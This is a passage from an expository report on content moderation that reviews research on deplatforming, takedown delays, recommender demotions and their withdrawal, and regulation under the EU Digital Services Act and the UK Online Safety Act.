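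The contrast with Reddit makes sense. Members of r/The_Donald had a forum on a site they used for many other things, and moving meant losing that convenience. Parler's users had already made the effort to join a fringe site and knew why they wanted one. They could easily switch to several others, so taking down one such site does little if the rest stay open.

Parler came back with stricter rules. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) reports that every measure of hostile language fell afterwards, and that users shared fewer articles from conspiracy and pseudoscience sites but linked to more sources of questionable reliability. Some of the improvement could have come from the angriest users staying on Gab, Rumble or Telegram. Still, the result suggests that moderation can influence people who have already moved to a fringe site.

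### The campaign against Kiwi Farms

The most ambitious attempt to remove a community from the whole internet was the 2022 campaign against Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members publish the personal details of their targets, many of them transgender, and harass them for years. One target, the Canadian streamer Clara Sorrenti, began the campaign that August to persuade technology companies to stop serving the forum. In early September it persuaded Cloudflare. Cloudflare protects websites from attacks that flood them with traffic, and a site as unpopular as Kiwi Farms can hardly stay online without such protection.

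Other companies followed, and the Internet Archive removed its copies of the forum. When Jim Watkins, who ran the message board 8kun, tried to help the forum, his own site went down. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson examined the outcome in *No Easy Way Out* (2023). Some of the forum's activity moved to Telegram, a messaging app, and visitors spread across web addresses the forum had previously abandoned. For several weeks the site was intermittently offline. Then the campaigners lost interest, the operator directed traffic back to the main address, and users quickly returned.

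The effort lapsed partly because the campaigners had to keep persuading each new supplier to refuse the forum, while the operator needed only one supplier of each service to accept it. No court had ordered the companies to act, and nothing stopped the operator from trying again. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson doubt that court orders against individual suppliers would work well either, unless the authorities can also stop the people who run the site.

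The campaign still had a lasting effect. Posts, active users and traffic fell by about half, similar to the fall in posts when the two Reddit communities moved. About 87% of casual users left, but half of the core members stayed. The publicity also attracted newcomers, who became more toxic over their first few weeks. The loss of casual users may be little comfort to the forum's targets, because a small group of committed members can do most of the stalking.

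### A smaller community or a more extreme one

Losing members and becoming more extreme have opposite effects, and it is possible to do a rough sum for r/The_Donald. The number of daily posts fell to 46% of its previous level. If the toxic share of all posts rose by 42%, as it did in posts about the community's favourite targets, the number of toxic posts fell to about 65% of its previous level:

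0.46 × 1.42 ≈ 0.65

The toxic share of posts would have had to more than double to offset the drop in volume. The community also mentioned its favourite targets less often right after the move, which further reduced the number of toxic posts about them. Measured by the number of toxic posts, the move reduced harm by a fair margin.

Counting toxic posts is a good way to measure the insults that an ordinary Reddit user might see. For those users the gain is larger than 35%, because few outsiders ever visit thedonald.win. But the count is a poor measure of violence, where one person matters more than thousands of rude posts. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say they don't know whether halving a community's posts is worth making each member 10% more toxic. None of the studies of these moves connects the posts with what members did offline, so the evidence can't settle the question for the most serious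 harms.

Toxicity is also a poor measure of extremism, since people can discuss an atrocity politely. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* cites an earlier finding that users banned from Twitter and Reddit became more active and more toxic on Gab. But Cima and colleagues cite research showing that politically polarized users were less toxic on Gettr, another alternative to Twitter, than on Twitter itself, probably because they met fewer opponents. A community may therefore become less toxic when it has no opponents around, even as its beliefs harden.

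In her book *Safe Havens for Hate* (2025), the political scientist Tamar Mitts argues that extremist groups survive because platforms' rules differ. A group can post its harshest material where the rules are loose and keep a milder presence where they are strict, so it can reach new people on one site and radicalize them on another. It can also cite its bans as proof of persecution when it recruits. On this view, measuring a ban's effect only on the platform that imposed it overstates the effect, and similar rules across platforms would leave these groups fewer places to go. Parler fits the argument well, but Reddit fits it only partly, because the communities that moved shrank even though sites with looser rules were available.

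If every platform had similar rules, someone banned by mistake would be shut out across the internet. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023), an earlier version of the Gettr research, compared verified Gettr users whom Twitter had banned with similar users who could still tweet. The two groups differed only in how much they used Gettr and how long they stayed, and the researchers warn that banned users come to depend wholly on fringe sites. Reinstating such users might therefore make them less dependent on those sites, but it would also give them back a mainstream audience.

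### Recruitment without a recommender

Reddit makes its forums easy to discover and join. A forum's popular posts can appear on the front page and in search results, and a curious reader can join with an account they already have. When a community has its own website, people have to look for it by name.

The number of new usernames fell by 96% when the incels moved and by 36% when r/The_Donald did. Part of the difference may be that Reddit had quarantined r/The_Donald eight months before the move, so the forum had already lost its place on the front page and in search. Reddit quarantined r/Incels only two weeks before banning it, so the figure from before the ban reflects a forum with full access to Reddit's audience. The incels' drop therefore includes the effect of losing the recommender, which the drop for r/The_Donald mostly excludes.

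The comparison is between two very different communities. Trump was also running for re-election and attracting supporters himself, and r/Braincels was absorbing new incels on Reddit. An old member who chose a new username would also count as a recruit. But studies of quarantines themselves had similar results. Russo and colleagues summarize them as finding a modest fall in recruitment and no significant fall in the toxicity of existing members, which is roughly what one would expect from a control that affects only distribution.

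A fall in recruitment takes time to show. Suppose that 200 people join a community each day and 2% of its members leave. It will settle at 10,000 members, because at that size 2% is also 200. If recruitment drops to 128 a day, a fall of 36%, nobody needs to leave any faster for the community to shrink:

128 / 0.02 = 6,400

With these invented figures, half of that decline takes about five weeks. If members are more loyal and only 0.2% leave each day, half takes almost a year. Studies that last a few months will therefore tend to understate the effect of losing the recommender on a loyal community.

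The people who still arrive are also more likely to be interested already, because someone who types in the address of a fringe site has usually heard of it and wants to see it. A post on a front page can reach people who know nothing about the movement. News coverage can replace some of the recommender's exposure for a while, as it did for Parler and Kiwi Farms, but it doesn't seem to make up for the attention that banned individuals lose. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) measured public interest in banned influencers through Google searches and visits to Wikipedia pages, and found that it fell after the bans.

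Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that if platforms are going to ban such a community, they should do it early. Each month that a mainstream platform recommends the community adds members who may later follow it to a site with no moderation. None of these studies follows a community that a mainstream platform let back in. If losing the recommender was the main reason for the decline, readmission would restore the supply of recruits, and any core members the forum had kept elsewhere would be ready to welcome them.

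## Designing recommenders so that lifting a control does not restore the harm

A control can keep a platform safer after it ends only if it has a lasting effect, such as fewer copies of the harmful content in circulation, fewer people trying to post it, or a recommender that no longer ranks it highly. Companies mostly design controls for the period when they are on. Some of the most effective ones have very little lasting effect, so lifting them could restore the harm quickly.

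### Removing posts within hours

Truong and colleagues took their takedown delays from a public EU database in which platforms record the posts they restrict. They found that the share of illegal posts still online after t days roughly follows

P(t) = e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the average delay before removal. They estimated τ at 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube. On this curve, about 80% of the illegal posts on Facebook are still up after a week. With an average delay of one day, about 0.1% would be.

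In one simulation, removing illegal posts after an average delay of under nine hours cut exposure to them by 95% or more. Removal after one day cut exposure by only about 60%, and removal after more than 46 days made no real difference.

YouTube's average delay is misleading because 92% of its records concern copyright. Its estimated delay for hate speech is 12 days, close to TikTok's 10. The records also leave out illegal posts that no platform caught, so the true delays are probably longer.

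Platforms report that they usually act within a day of a complaint, which suggests that most of the delay comes before anyone notices the post. A strict deadline for answering complaints would therefore achieve little and could push companies to delete lawful posts in a hurry. Truong and colleagues suggest immediately removing only the obvious cases and demoting doubtful posts while reviewers check them.

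Removing harmful content quickly leaves few copies behind, but it also leaves a large audience that has never seen the material and might share it. Faster removal therefore doesn't make a policy safer to end.

### Matching copies of a known file

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast, and the video had about 4,000 views before the company took it down. In the next 24 hours the company removed 1.5 million copies. It blocked 1.2 million during upload, but about 300,000 got onto the site before they were removed.

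Facebook could block so many uploads because it didn't need to judge each one. A matching system reduces a picture or video frame to a short fingerprint, for example by shrinking it and recording which areas are lighter than their neighbours. It then compares each new upload's fingerprint with a list of fingerprints from banned content. The system allows for small differences, so it still detects a slightly compressed copy.

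Matching can miss heavily edited copies of a video. People cropped the Christchurch video, added borders or filmed it playing on a screen, and Facebook eventually identified more than 800 visually distinct versions. It began matching soundtracks as well to catch some of them. Looser matching would catch more edited copies but also block more harmless videos.

AI tools make this problem harder because they can generate a new version of a scene from another angle or in another style, and its fingerprint may have nothing in common with the original's. A classifier that recognizes what a video depicts could still catch the new version, but it is more likely than fingerprint matching to confuse propaganda with news reports about the attack.

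Matching is still one of the better controls to keep when a company lifts others. The company could relax its general rules on violent content but keep blocking a short list of specific files, with little effect on other people's speech. Companies also share these lists, which makes it harder for blocked files to move to other sites, but a mistaken entry can then block a lawful video on several sites at once.

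### Limits on resharing that ignore content

A platform can also slow the spread of all posts. It can cap how many people a user may forward a post to, or make users wait before they reshare it. A cap lowers the reproduction number, while a delay may leave it unchanged but gives reviewers more time. In the invented cascade from the first section, ten rounds of sharing produced about 8,500 views. If each round takes an hour, reviewers have ten hours to act before that point, but if a delay stretches each round to six hours, they have 60.

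These limits don't require a company to decide what is false, so there is less political pressure to end them, but their drawbacks affect everyone. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) modelled a circuit breaker that stops any viral post at a fixed number of engagements until a moderator approves it. This rule would delay a viral flood warning as well as a hoax. When Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds around the 2020 election, those users saw less news from untrustworthy sources but also knew less about current events.

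Some critics of recommenders would go further and replace ranking with a chronological feed. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) simulated this in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, using a model fitted to Italian retweets from 2018 to 2022. The chronological feed spread users' attention across more accounts and made the audience less divided into separate camps, though engagement fell modestly. But the model doesn't track harmful posts, and simulated users can't retweet an account they hadn't retweeted the month before. A chronological feed also removes the demotions built into ranking. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, people given a chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources.

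### Combining several modest measures

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) tried to work out how much several weaker measures could achieve together. For *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, they fitted a model to 454 bursts of misleading claims on Twitter around the 2020 US election, about 10.5 million posts in all. The model moves in five-minute steps:

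expected posts at step t = exp(α + βvₜ₋₁)

vₜ = vₜ₋₁δe^(−λt) + xₜ₋₁

Here v is the topic's "virality", x is the logarithm of the combined follower count of everyone who posted in a step, and α is a baseline rate of posting. β sets how strongly virality leads to new posts, while δ and λ make it fade as people lose interest. The researchers changed one part of the model at a time and counted the posts that resulted:

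| Measure | Reduction in posts |
|---|---|
| Remove everything on the topic after 30 minutes | 94% |
| Remove everything on the topic after four hours | 56% |
| Cut virality by 10% after four hours | 45% |
| Prompts that make users 10% less likely to share | 26% |
| Ban verified accounts after three incidents | 13% |
| Modest combination | 53% |
| Stronger combination | 63% |

The modest combination waits two hours, then cuts virality by 10% for only one topic in 20, and removes a fifth of those topics two hours later. It also includes the 10% prompts, keeps existing bans in place, and applies the three-incident rule to verified accounts and those with over 100,000 followers. Together, these measures work about as well as removing every misleading topic within four hours, which no platform could do.

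The 10% cut in virality is much stronger than it sounds, because virality is on a logarithmic scale. If we ignore what carries over from earlier steps, taking 10% off the logarithm of an audience of 1 million leaves about 250,000 people, a cut of 75%. The prompts take 10% off the audience itself. The two rows of the table therefore compare measures of different strengths, and a company that reduced views by 10% shouldn't expect a 45% drop in posts.

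Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that larger bursts led to more discussion afterwards, and they infer that shrinking a burst would shrink the discussion that follows. If so, a control's benefits could outlast it. But an appealing story tends to have both a large burst and prolonged discussion afterwards, and suppressing the burst doesn't make the story less appealing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that too small a shock may bring only short-term change while the system adapts.

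QAnon accounts may have adapted to Twitter's 2020 action against them by posting more. According to *Characterizing Online Engagement with Disinformation and Conspiracies* (2021), daily retweets per QAnon tweet fell by 12.5% in the later part of the period after Twitter acted. But QAnon accounts tweeted 22% more, so total retweets rose by about 7%. The approaching election could also explain the extra tweets. Bak-Coleman's model cannot represent people who post more in response to a control. Prompts may also lose their effect with repetition, according to *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts*.

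Nobody has tested the combination of policies on a real platform. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say a proper test would require Twitter to adopt the policies in some places and not others. They considered this impractical, and unethical before other scientists had examined the idea. They checked that the model could reproduce the original bursts, but this doesn't show that it predicts the effect of a new policy. Pisani and colleagues point out that the model also has no network of users and no recommender, so it can't show how ranking would change when a measure begins or ends.

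### People who go looking for toxic posts

Changing a recommender doesn't remove some users' demand for harmful content. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Aarushi Kalra reports a randomized experiment on millions of users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok, which replaced personalized ranking with randomly chosen posts for some of them. These users saw fewer toxic posts, mainly because those who had previously liked such posts used the platform less. When they did see a toxic post, they were more likely to engage with it than before, and survey answers suggested that some had moved to other platforms. Their interest seems to have survived the change, so they would be a ready audience if the old ranking returned.

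Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) found a similar shift between sites in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks.

The extension hid about 7% of what the treated group would have seen. The group spent 9% less time on Facebook and 22% more on other sites where the extension hid nothing, mainly social media such as Reddit.

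The treated group's own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. A control that makes people less hostile could have benefits after it is lifted, if their new habits last. But Facebook would have lost about a quarter of the advertising views from these users' browsers, which gives a company a reason to relax such a control.

### What the ranker learns during a demotion

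A recommender trained on past engagement learns partly from its own earlier recommendations. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) describes a loop in which a model determines what people see, this skews the data on what they like, and the next model trains on the skewed data. A demotion adds another skew, which could raise or lower the content's ranking once the demotion ends.

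Suppose a type of post gets 1 million views a day and 5% of viewers like it. The platform then demotes it to 100,000 views, mostly by the authors' followers, and 8% of them like it. Total likes have fallen by 84%, but the rate has gone up. A ranker that predicts the chance of a like without accounting for who saw the posts would now predict a higher chance for everyone. If the platform then lifted the demotion, the ranker would overestimate how often strangers like the posts, and could start them out higher than before. A good ranker has data on who follows whom, which should reduce this error.

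Demoted posts might also stay down after the demotion ends. *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (2021) proves that, under simplified conditions, a system that ignores how often it showed each item will recommend rarely shown items less and less. The usual remedy is to correct for past exposure so that items are not penalized for having been shown rarely, but this could bring back harmful posts along with good ones.

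No published study appears to have tested either prediction by ending a demotion on a live platform and following the ranker through retraining. The closest evidence concerns other problems. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) reports that a new ranking model trained on data shaped by the current model could not outperform the current one. Pinterest's engineers fixed this by showing unranked random results for a small share of requests and training on the responses. Doing the same with demoted posts would mean deliberately showing some people harmful material.

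In the browser experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that the posts the platforms offered, including those the extension then hid, were equally toxic in both groups. Six weeks of hiding toxic posts had not changed what the recommenders selected, so those posts would probably have reappeared as soon as a user removed the extension.

A safer design stores the reason for a demotion where retraining can't overwrite it. Meta does this for topics that Instagram users say they don't want, as Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) explain in *CLEAR*. The system stores these choices separately from the interests it infers, and they take priority until the user changes them. Unwanted topics still appear sometimes, but in a randomized test, also demoting posts similar to the unwanted topic made it 11.8% less likely to reappear the same day. Demoting a hoax is much harder than demoting reality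 TV for someone who dislikes it, because the people spreading the hoax are trying to evade detection. Even so, storing the reason for the demotion separately would let a company retrain its ranker without accidentally ending the demotion.

### Filters on the user's side

Users could also run their own filters, which would keep working when a platform changed its rules. Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak (2026) tested two kinds in *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*. They simulated 18,000 YouTube viewers, whose starting histories contained 0%, 25% or 50% harmful videos. In each of 30 rounds, each viewer received recommendations and picked one to watch, usually from near the top. One filter moved probably harmful videos to the bottom of the list, and the other replaced them with random harmless ones.

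The researchers measured YouTube's recommendations before the filter changed them, which is roughly what a viewer would see on switching the filter off. After 30 rounds, 4.16% of these recommendations were harmful with a filter and 4.70% without one. Moving videos down worked better than replacing them, perhaps because random replacements gave YouTube confusing information about the viewer's tastes. These are the changes on the homepage, in percentage points:

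| Harmful videos in starting history | No filter | Harmful videos moved down |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2.5 | +0.8 |
| 25% | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| 50% | −1.7 | −3.1 |

YouTube's recommender therefore seems to have learned a little from the filtered viewing, unlike the recommenders in the browser experiment. The simulated viewers watched only through the filter, while real people also watch on phones and have years of viewing history. The benefit wasn't statistically significant for physical harm, sexual content or hate taken separately, nor was the change on YouTube's "Up Next" list. The same classifier chose which videos to filter and measured the result, so any harmful videos it couldn't recognize would have been neither filtered nor counted.

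A filter protects only the people who install it, and those who enjoy toxic posts won't, but it silences nobody. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes a similar trade-off: changes to whole systems may do more to limit misinformation, but measures aimed at individuals pose less risk to free expression. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains that researchers can already rearrange real users' feeds through a browser extension, so they could test what happens after people turn a filter off.

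### Withdrawing a control in stages

A company can find out whether a demotion is still needed by lifting it gradually for randomly chosen users. It might keep the demotion throughout for 10% of users, then lift it for 5% of the others, then 25%, and so on. Because the groups are random, an election or a scandal should affect them equally. Facebook reduced some of its emergency measures in steps in December 2020, but over about a week and with no published comparison.

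Companies already run similar tests for other purposes. Guo and colleagues divided Instagram users into five groups and removed one more part of the system from each successive group, to measure how often people still received videos on topics they had asked for. Removing each of the three main parts lowered that rate by 9 to 14 percentage points. The exact figures depend on the order of removal, as they would if a company removed several overlapping controls one at a time.

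Resharing creates a difficulty that a simple comparison of users would miss. In the invented cascade from the first section, a demotion halves the views per share and so lowers the reproduction number from 1.5 to 0.75. If the platform lifts it for a random fraction f of users, the number becomes 0.75 + 0.75f:

| Users without the control | Reproduction number | Expected shares from one post |
|---|---|---|
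| None | 0.75 | 4 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 4.7 |
| 25% | 0.94 | 16 |
| More than a third | Above 1 | Keeps growing |

At every stage, users without the control see each share twice as often as those with it, so the gap between the groups looks stable. But total views rise in both groups and eventually surge, so a withdrawal that looked safe at 5% of users could fail at 40%. The company should therefore also lift the control completely in a few randomly chosen countries or language communities and keep it in similar ones. Fewer posts cross between such communities, so the comparison captures more of the effect of resharing.

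Before starting the test, the company should write down what it will measure. The main measure should be views of material that broke the old rule, as judged by reviewers who don't know which group a view came from. The company should also count the people who see a lot of this material, since an average can hide them, and the harmless posts that regain their audience. If 0.1% of views are harmful, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.12% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 430,000 randomly sampled views per group. Comparing whole communities requires more. Few companies would label that many by hand, but reviewers could focus on views that a classifier had flagged and check a smaller sample of the rest.

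The company also has to set the stopping rule before the test starts. For example, it might restore the control if views of harmful content in the communities where it was lifted exceed those in the others by 20% for two weeks running. Without such a rule, managers can explain away a bad result if they want the control gone, or react to one bad day if they want to keep it. The test should run for months, because banned creators may return slowly and authors need time to learn what spreads again. Running it for death threats or child abuse material would be wrong, because even a small increase would do serious harm.

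### The case against permanent controls

A company that never lifted its controls would avoid the risk of a rebound, but wrongful removals and demotions would continue indefinitely, even after the original danger had passed. In early 2021, Facebook removed claims that COVID-19 was man-made, then stopped that May as investigations into the virus's origin continued. Meta's demotion of political content also reduced reactions to reputable news outlets, and those reactions had not recovered by February 2025.

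Automation adds to this concern. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review in June. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) says the company wanted AI to do more than 90% of the review for some formats by the end of the year. In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI systems missed nuance, especially outside English, and wrongly removed posts. Summarizing their account in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) adds that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. ipress.ua's *Це справжній хаос*, a Ukrainian article on the same report, mentions wrongful account blocks at politically critical moments. These accounts come from unnamed staff and campaigners, so they can't establish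 how common the errors are.

Meta replied that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Even if this is right, the total number of mistakes depends on how many decisions the systems make. If the 13% refers to mistakes per decision, making 15% more decisions would cancel the improvement. An average can also hide poor results in particular languages. A model that misclassifies a slogan may repeat the error in every post that uses it, whereas human reviewers would probably disagree with one another. During an election, such an error could silence a whole side of an argument.

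In *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, Heer (2026) quotes the writer Charles Arthur, who points out that people who moderate the worst material suffer trauma from it, while AI moderation brings complaints about jobs and accountability. Heer thinks both methods have serious problems at Meta's size. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accept that automation will continue and call for more accountability.

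Wrongful removals are unjust, but the strongest argument against reducing controls is that leaving people unprotected is unjust too. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* argues that weak moderation does the most harm in the Global South, where online abuse has quickly led to offline persecution. People there could suffer from both too much automated removal and too little protection, so tightening or relaxing controls uniformly worldwide would serve them badly.

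Both sides' concerns are easier to meet if some controls last longer than others. Resharing limits and lists of known violent files can reasonably stay in place, because they involve few judgements about opinion. Demotions of disputed political or scientific claims should have an expiry date. A company that wants to renew one should have to show that the harm would otherwise return, using evidence from users or communities where it has lifted the control.

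## Auditing for harm that returns: the EU Digital Services Act and outside tests

Few governments make a company check what will happen before it relaxes a control. The European Union comes closest with its Digital Services Act. The Act covers online platforms of every size, but as the law professor Peers (2026) explains, its most prominent part is a special regime for the biggest, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They include Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X. The European Commission, the EU's executive, added Reddit in August 2026.

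### Whether removing a safeguard counts as a change

Every year, these platforms must assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections and public health, and consider how recommenders and moderation affect those risks. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce the risks, pay an independent auditor to check their compliance, and give researchers access to data. Only the Commission can enforce the risk duties, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*.

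A platform must also do a new risk assessment before "deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. This clearly covers a major new feature, but less clearly covers switching off a demotion, because a company could argue that it has deployed nothing. One could reply that a recommender without the demotion is a different recommender, and that a company that once listed the demotion among its steps to reduce a risk should have to explain what now reduces that risk. Requiring a new assessment in such cases fits the purpose of the law better, but no court appears to have ruled on the question.

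In the best-known use of the rule, the Commission opened a case against TikTok in April 2024 for launching TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing the risks. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later and agreed in August to withdraw them from the EU permanently. The Commission could act that quickly partly because anyone could see the new app, whereas outsiders may not notice for months when a company quietly ends a demotion.

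The yearly assessments are too slow to fill this gap. Platforms completed the first round in August 2023, but the public could not read the results until November 2024. By comparison, large misinformation cascades on Facebook grew about tenfold within weeks in December 2020. The yearly audits check whether a company has met its duties, so a company could pass while views of harmful content were rising.

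### Fines and open cases up to December 2026

The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, fining X €120 million for misleading blue ticks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to research. The table lists the later fines and the main 2026 cases about recommenders or risk assessments.

| Date | Company | Action | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | €120 million fine | Blue ticks, advertising archive, researchers' access |
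| January 2026 | X | Investigation | Grok and X's recommender |
| May 2026 | Temu | €200 million fine | Illegal products |
| July 2026 | Meta | Preliminary findings | Addictive design, including recommendations |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | €550 million fine | Counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products |
| November 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary findings | "Rabbit holes" in the "For You" feed |
| December 2026 | Meta | Preliminary findings | Scam advertisements |

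Two online shops account for €750 million of the €870 million in fines so far. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) describes the AliExpress penalty as the largest yet.

The November case against TikTok matters most for recommenders. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called it the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The Commission objects that the feed keeps offering people more of what they have watched, even when the videos are about sadness or body image. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users say they want.

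The Commission also found that TikTok's "not interested" button did not effectively reduce how often people were recommended harmful videos. This finding concerns suppressed content returning, but only within one person's feed. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can still contest them.

The December case against Meta shows how a company's yearly assessments can be compared. Meta identified scam advertisements as a risk, and that risk stayed largely unchanged through its first four reports, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The same comparison could reveal a harm that had gone away and come back, if the company measured it the same way every year.

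The removal of a filter would also have to appear in the company's reports. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual reports mentioned the chatbot Grok as a risk, although X had built it into the platform. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to alter photographs of real people, and Vergnolle puts the number of resulting child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. One of X's reports had classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item". If a company can leave out a chatbot that its users see every day, it could more easily leave out a filter it has stopped using.

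None of the cases in the table is mainly about a safeguard that a platform removed. An older case, which the Commission opened against Meta in April 2024, comes closer because its concerns included Meta's plan to close CrowdTangle, the tool for monitoring popular posts, without an adequate replacement. The Commission also questioned a control that was then still in place, Meta's demotion of political content, which Meta chose to end in January 2025. No published assessment or audit appears to have compared views of harmful content before and after a platform lifted a control.

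Two recent settlements could make such comparisons easier. Temu's plan, which the Commission accepted in October 2026, commits the company to using "reliable metrics" to measure whether its safeguards reduce the spread of illegal items, and to checking whether its recommenders increase it (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026). If Temu later dropped one of those safeguards, the earlier measurements would provide a baseline.

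Meta's commitments of 30 November concern user reports, which the company has relied on more since cutting automatic detection. Meta has four months to make illegal content easier to report and its decisions easier to challenge, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

### What Meta disclosed under the disinformation code

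Platforms that signed the EU's code on disinformation also publish regular reports about it. The code became part of the Act's audit system in July 2025. Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, its report for the second half of that year, is a fair example of these reports.

Its summary covers the changes of January 2025 in two sentences. Meta writes that it continues "to evaluate the applicability of these practices" to its products and regularly reviews whether to make adjustments after changes such as Community Notes. Fact-checkers were still rating posts for Meta in the EU at the time, and the two sentences leave open whether and when this work will end.

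The figures on advertising are hard to use. According to the summary, Meta removed over 6 million advertisements for breaking its misinformation policy. The detailed table lists over 250,000, in a category covering harmful health misinformation, inauthentic behaviour and interference with voting or the census. Different definitions may explain the gap, but the table also has an obvious error. For Germany, it lists more removals in this one category (over 23,000) than removals of all kinds (over 21,000), and Estonia's figures have the same problem. Meta revised this part of the report in June 2026.

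Even accurate counts of removals couldn't reveal a rebound. If Meta removed half as many false advertisements next year, there might be fewer of them, or Meta might be looking less hard.

### Ofcom's rules on recommenders in the UK

British law is clearer about removing a safeguard. The Online Safety Act requires a company to assess the effect on illegal content before making "any significant change" to a service's design or operation, and a similar rule protects children. Ending a major demotion is plainly a change in how a service operates, whether or not the company "deploys" anything.

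Ofcom, the regulator, publishes codes of practice that companies can follow to comply. Under one measure, a service with at least a medium risk of two or more listed kinds of illegal harm should collect safety data when it tests recommender changes on real users, so that it can see whether a new version would expose people to more illegal content. Such a test resembles the staged withdrawal described in the previous section. But the measure applies only when a company chooses to run a test, so a company that ends a demotion for all users at once would not have to collect the data.

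Other measures apply to children's feeds, where recommenders should keep out material that is likely to be pornography or to encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and should make violent and abusive material less prominent. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that recommenders should also hold back posts that may be illegal until someone has reviewed them.

The UK rules are narrower in scope than the EU's. They mostly do not cover lawful falsehoods shown to adults, so a British company could stop demoting election denial or vaccine rumours without assessing the effect. The EU's Act covers risks to elections and public health but is vaguer about which changes require an assessment in advance.

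### Four ways to test a platform from outside

Researchers who don't want to wait for a regulator have several methods, and each detects a different part of a return.

| Method | What it can show about a return | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sock-puppet audit | Whether the recommender again offers the material to a certain kind of user | Can't show how many real people see it |
| Donated user data | What real people saw and how they got to it | Volunteers are few and may be unusual |
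| Repeated prevalence survey | Whether harmful material takes up a larger share of views | Needs view counts and a lot of labelling |
| Count of public posts | Whether people are posting more of it | Can't show who sees it |

Sock-puppet audits isolate the recommender best of the four, because researchers can make the test accounts behave identically before and after a change. *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms* (Rogers, 2025) describes one in which researchers built a profile around an interest in Viking culture to see whether Google and YouTube would lead it to extremist material. Neither recommended any, so the researchers had to search for it. Repeating this audit after YouTube relaxed its demotion would be a cheap and informative test.

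Such a test could still miss a rebound among the people most at risk. Bisbee and colleagues found that YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election, and a new profile built around an interest in Vikings may not resemble them. Researchers also need to start testing before the controls change, and companies rarely warn them.

Rogers also describes repeatedly archiving posts that a platform might remove or demote, along with their ranking and any removal notice. Doing this for a fixed list of posts could help show when a company made a change it never announced.

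Researchers can use donated data to separate views that came through recommendations from those that came through subscriptions or outside links. This would be especially useful for studying banned creators who return to YouTube with no subscribers. But a few people do most of the viewing. In the study by Chen and colleagues, about seven participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. If two of them had stopped watching for a while, the panel's viewing could have fallen sharply without any change at YouTube.

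The largest independent prevalence survey so far is SIMODS, led by the fact-checking organization Science Feedback. PPC Land reports that it covered about 2.6 million posts with 24 billion views in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, from 17 March to 13 April 2025. Professional fact-checkers judged the content, and the researchers weighted the results by exposure. Misinformation made up about 20% of what people saw on TikTok, 13% on Facebook, 11% on X, 8% each on YouTube and Instagram, and 2% on LinkedIn.

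These percentages are far above the prevalence figures that Meta publishes, mainly because they measure something different. On every platform but LinkedIn, the researchers found posts by searching for keywords on health, the war in Ukraine, climate change, migration and national politics. The 13% for Facebook is therefore a share of views of posts on subjects that attract misinformation. It also includes false claims that Facebook's rules allow.

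One survey can't show whether harmful content has returned, but Science Feedback planned a second for early 2026. If Meta ends fact-checking in Europe, the first survey could be a baseline, because it measured Facebook there while fact-checkers could still have posts demoted. The other platforms could then serve as a comparison group.

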